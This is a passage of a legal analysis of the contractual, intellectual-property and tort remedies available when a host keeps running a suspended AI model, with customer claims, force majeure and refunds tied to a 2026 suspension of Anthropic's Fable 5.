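Damages for breach of contract are supposed to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the host had kept its promise. The developer has to prove that the breach caused a loss and that the loss wasn't too remote. A full claim commonly takes a year or more, by which time most suspensions will be over.

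If the host keeps running the model for three weeks and pays the developer its usual share of sales, the developer earns money from the breach. If somebody uses the model during that time to help make a weapon, the loss falls on the victims, and the developer can't recover it on their behalf. The developer may lose money itself if the victims sue it, a government fines it or other customers leave, but it will struggle to prove that customers left because one host refused to suspend the model.

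English law offers two narrow remedies to a developer that has suffered no financial loss. In *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that a claimant can sometimes recover what it could reasonably have charged for releasing the defendant from a promise, mainly where the breach takes away something like an intellectual property right or control over confidential information. A developer that delivered secret weights could argue that its case fits this description fairly well. The developer could also claim the host's profits. The House of Lords allowed such a claim in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) against a former spy who had published his memoirs in breach of his promise to the government, but described it as a remedy for exceptional cases. A host that made very large profits by selling access to a suspended model might be exceptional enough, but this is too uncertain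 for the developer to rely on.

### A customer that has paid $2 million

Anthropic's terms limit both sides' liability equally. Neither side is liable for consequential, incidental or other indirect damages, "including lost profits", or for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose Anthropic had let a customer in California run its own copy of a model on these terms, with an added duty to stop running it when Anthropic suspends it. (Anthropic isn't known to do this, and an ordinary customer has no copy to run.) The customer has paid $2 million in the past year. It ignores a suspension for 30 days, and in that time a user of its product attacks a water company with the model.

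The losses in the table are invented.

| Loss | Amount | What Anthropic could probably recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid fees for the 30 days | About $164,000 | All of it, probably outside the cap, because a debt isn't damages |
| Staff and lawyers who traced the copy | $200,000 | Possibly nothing, because the terms exclude incidental damages |
| Contracts lost with other customers | $5 million | Nothing |
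| A government fine on Anthropic | $3 million | Probably nothing, because it looks like an indirect loss, and $2 million at most |
| The water company's loss | $6 million | Nothing, unless the water company wins a claim against Anthropic |

The cap matters only if Anthropic has losses that the exclusion doesn't cover, and here it may have almost none. The size of the cap is also uncertain, because the terms don't specify the date from which to count back 12 months. If an arbitrator counted back from the date of the award, and the customer had stopped paying a year earlier, the cap would be zero. Anthropic would argue for counting back from the breach, which seems the more sensible reading.

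The water company's claim could change the result because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The customer must cover a court judgment against Anthropic if the claim relates to a user's prompts, or to use that breaks the usage policy, the service-specific terms or certain restrictions, such as the ban on duplicating the services. The indemnity would very likely cover an attack on a water company, so the customer might owe the full $6 million. But it doesn't mention the general promise to obey the law or the policy on supported regions, so it might not apply if the customer had only served people in a country that the suspension covered and they had done nothing harmful with the model.

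The indemnity is unlikely to cover the fine. A fine imposed by an agency isn't a court judgment in favour of a third party, and the indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

Neither the cap nor the exclusion prevents an injunction, because both limit only liability for damages. The section on disputes expressly allows each side to seek equitable relief. A customer that expected to earn $10 million from a product built on the model might risk $2 million in damages, but it would probably be more reluctant to defy a court order.

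### An agreed sum for each day

The parties could agree in advance on damages for each day the customer runs the model after the deadline. At $100,000 a day, the customer would owe $3 million after 30 days, and Anthropic would only have to prove the number of days. The contract would need to exempt these damages from its other limits. Otherwise the customer could argue that the limits apply to them too, which would cap the amount owed at $2 million, reached on the twentieth day.

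English courts won't enforce a sum payable on breach of contract if it is a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the seller of a controlling stake in an advertising group had agreed that if he later competed with the business, he would lose later instalments of the price and have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The Supreme Court upheld these terms. It held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that this interest can go beyond compensation for a loss.

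In the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour. The company that managed the car park had lost nothing, but the charge was valid because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers. A developer can argue by analogy that it has a legitimate interest in stopping a dangerous model even if it can't point to a loss of its own.

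A payment of $100,000 a day is about 18 times what this customer paid on an average day. That isn't necessarily too much if the model helps people design pathogens. The same amount would be harder to defend for a suspension over faulty billing software, so the contract should set lower rates for less serious triggers.

American law ties the agreed sum more closely to the developer's own losses. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, agreed damages must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. California's Civil Code makes the term easier to enforce, because in a business contract the other side has to show that the sum was unreasonable when they signed. But Californian courts still look for a reasonable relationship between the sum and the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. To justify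 the sum, Anthropic could point to government penalties and the cost of an investigation. Harm to the public is a weaker basis, since Anthropic wouldn't bear it directly.

Irish law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with European customers, is stricter than English law on penalty clauses. In *Sheehan v Breccia* (2018), Ireland's Court of Appeal declined to adopt the *Makdessi* test because it considered itself bound by older decisions that require the sum to be a genuine estimate of the loss. The same daily sum might therefore be enforceable in a contract governed by English law but not in one governed by Irish law.

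The host may treat a large agreed sum for breach as the price of keeping the model on, and tell a judge that no injunction is needed because the parties have already decided what a breach is worth. The contract should provide that payment doesn't permit the host to run the model and doesn't replace an order to stop.

### Claims that don't depend on the host's promise

Copyright and trade-secret claims can reach people who are not party to the contract, and they allow damages to be measured differently. For a copyright claim, the developer has to show that it owns a protected work and that the host copied it without permission. It is doubtful whether American copyright law protects model weights. Even if it does, it caps statutory damages for wilful infringement at $150,000 per work, so a developer with one model and no provable loss would recover little.

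A trade-secret claim works only if the weights are still secret and the host no longer has permission to use them. American courts can award the wrongdoer's profits and, in extraordinary cases, can order property seized before the other side hears about the claim. An urgent injunction on this claim takes about as long to get as one for breach of contract. If the copy is in Brazil, an American court might also require evidence that part of the misuse took place in the United States.

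Suing for theft of a secret doesn't necessarily avoid Anthropic's $2 million cap, which covers all claims related to the terms, including torts (civil wrongs other than breaches of contract). But California doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a cap on damages as well as to complete exclusions, but held that parties can still limit damages for a pure breach of contract. The cap might therefore not protect a customer that deliberately misused secret weights, though it would still protect one that only broke its promise to stop.

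If someone persuaded or pressured the host to ignore the suspension, the developer may be able to sue that person for inducing a breach of contract. For example, a Brazilian bank that knows about the suspension clause might offer the host double its usual fee to ignore it. Under *OBG v Allan* (2007), the leading English case, the developer would have to show that the bank knew it was inducing a breach and intended to do so. Californian law similarly requires a valid contract, the bank's knowledge of it, intentional acts designed to cause a breach, an actual breach and resulting damage.

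The bank's best defence is that it didn't know about the contract, which is plausible because supply agreements are mostly confidential. Once the developer writes to the bank about the clause, the bank can no longer claim ignorance. The developer's claim against the bank also fails if the host had already decided to keep running the model and the bank merely remained a customer. A court can stop the bank within days with a temporary injunction, but that may not stop the host.

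The same rule could also be used against the developer. If the developer demands that a host switch off a model the host has promised to its customers, those customers might accuse the developer of inducing a breach. The developer could answer that it was exercising its own contractual right, which courts can accept as a justification, particularly if that right predates the host's promise to its customers. A developer that had no suspension clause and relied on threatening to withhold future models would have a weaker answer.

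A developer can report the host to a regulator in a few minutes, without needing a cause of action. The regulator may act within days or not at all, and can do little if no local law requires the host to stop. The developer also has to consider that, if it delivered weights to a host that then ignored an American order, the Commerce Department may investigate the developer first.

### What customers can claim

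The only known lawsuit over the June 2026 suspension was against the American government. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the directive aside. Although the company is American, some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion argued that AI moves so quickly that a company can't regain the ground it loses while a model is off. That argument supports an injunction, since damages would come too late to help.

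The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so the case didn't settle whether the directive was lawful.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion asserted in its complaint a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Yet Legion didn't sue Anthropic, as Thubron also notes in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off*. If Legion had bought access on the standard terms, suing Anthropic would have been difficult, because those terms don't guarantee any particular model and exclude all liability for a suspension on one of the listed grounds.

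That exclusion would not apply to a customer that Anthropic suspended without a valid ground, but the general limits would. Suppose that Anthropic suspended the customer that paid $2 million by mistake, and that during a month without access the customer lost $800,000 in profits and spent $100,000 on moving to another developer's model. The terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, so the customer might recover nothing, even though its losses are less than half the cap. It could ask for an injunction restoring access and, if the court followed English law, rely on the same argument as the licensee in *AB v CD*. That would be a reasonable request after a mistake, but in June, while the directive stood, no American judge was likely to order Anthropic to serve a foreign customer.

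A suspension can also be justified at first and then last too long. Anthropic must use reasonable efforts to restore access as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured. It easily met that standard on its own service in June, when it restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. If it had waited until August, a customer could have argued that the later weeks were no longer a suspension on a listed ground, and so fell outside the no-liability clause. Anthropic would have replied that the clause covers every consequence of the original suspension. The customer has the better argument, because otherwise the duty to restore access would have very little effect.

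### Force majeure

Anthropic's force majeure clause excuses failures caused by circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control, but it names no particular events, such as government orders. The effect of that omission depends on the governing law. *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that New York courts excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event that prevented performance, while Delaware courts have been willing to enforce broad wording between sophisticated companies.

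Anthropic's contracts use Californian or Irish law instead. California's Civil Code excuses a party when "operation of law" prevents it from performing, even if the contract says otherwise. That would probably have excused Anthropic for cutting off a foreign customer in June, but it is a weaker defence of its decision to cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The company relying on force majeure has to prove which obligation was affected, that the event caused the failure, and what the company did to limit the damage. Quinn Emanuel also warns against claiming too much. If a host suspended every Claude model because of an order about Fable 5, its customers might treat the notice as a refusal to perform the contract and end the contract.

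Force majeure excuses the failure to perform but doesn't normally settle who pays for the lost time. Anthropic's clause has no notice period and no date after which the customer may end the contract and get its money back. That is acceptable for a customer on usage-based pricing, which pays nothing for a model it can't use, but not for a business that has prepaid for a year.

### Credits, refunds and leaving

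Companies that sell online services often promise a minimum uptime and credit customers' future bills when they miss it. Anthropic's standard commercial terms contain no such promise. A negotiated contract may include one, but most uptime promises exclude downtime caused by law or government order, according to Terms.Law, a commentary by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov. Under that exclusion, the supplier would owe customers no credit for a nineteen-day suspension.

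Tokmakov proposes a compromise in which a suspension required by law earns the customer no credits but still counts towards a limit on total downtime. Once the service has been off for an agreed number of days, the customer can stop paying, and later it can end the contract and get a refund for the unused period. This seems fair to both sides, since the customer pays only for the service it receives and the supplier owes no damages for a suspension it didn't cause. It also gives the developer no financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early, so long as the refund is its only cost.

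A customer can end its contract with Anthropic at any time by giving notice, with no waiting period, but the standard terms don't provide for a refund if it does. Ending the contract for a material breach would not have helped in June, because Anthropic has 30 days to fix a breach, and the suspension was shorter than that.

Individual subscribers did somewhat better, at least in Europe. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based on users' accounts, describes emails from Anthropic offering the partial refunds to people who had upgraded just after the launch. Some Americans complained that they had cancelled in time and received nothing. Europeans had more success because EU consumer law lets people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Tech Jacks Solutions noted that Anthropic's policy is usually not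 to refund payments, and advised customers to get the exception confirmed before cancelling. These refunds were for subscriptions, and the EU right to withdraw is for consumers, so neither would help a business that had built a product on Fable 5.

Anthropic also compensated subscribers with more days of access. It had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June, but the suspension ended that access after three days. When the model returned, TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* criticised the new offer for being shorter than the original. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* reports that Anthropic then extended the offer repeatedly, eventually to 19 July. If access was continuous from 1 July, subscribers got more included days than Anthropic had first promised, though not on the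 dates they had planned for.

Subscribers have sued Anthropic over shortfalls other than the suspension. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Sued for Fraud* describes a proposed class action by Karl Kahn, who claims that the expensive Max plans provided far less usage than advertised. In July, Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, reported another, over reduced access and quality. Someone who upgraded because of the promise of access until 22 June could make a similar argument about advertising. Anthropic would presumably point to the government's order and the extra days in July.

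Businesses in the middle of the supply chain are the most exposed. Suppose a software firm promised its clients a contract-review tool "powered by Claude Fable 5" and bought the model on Anthropic's standard terms. In June its clients could have claimed against it for breach, but it would have had no claim against Anthropic. Terms.Law recommends that such a firm copy its supplier's right to suspend into its own customer contracts. The firm should also promise a function, such as contract review of a stated quality, and keep the right to change the model behind it. A firm with that wording could have moved its clients to Claude Opus 4.8 on the evening of 12 June without asking permission, provided the older model was good enough for the job.
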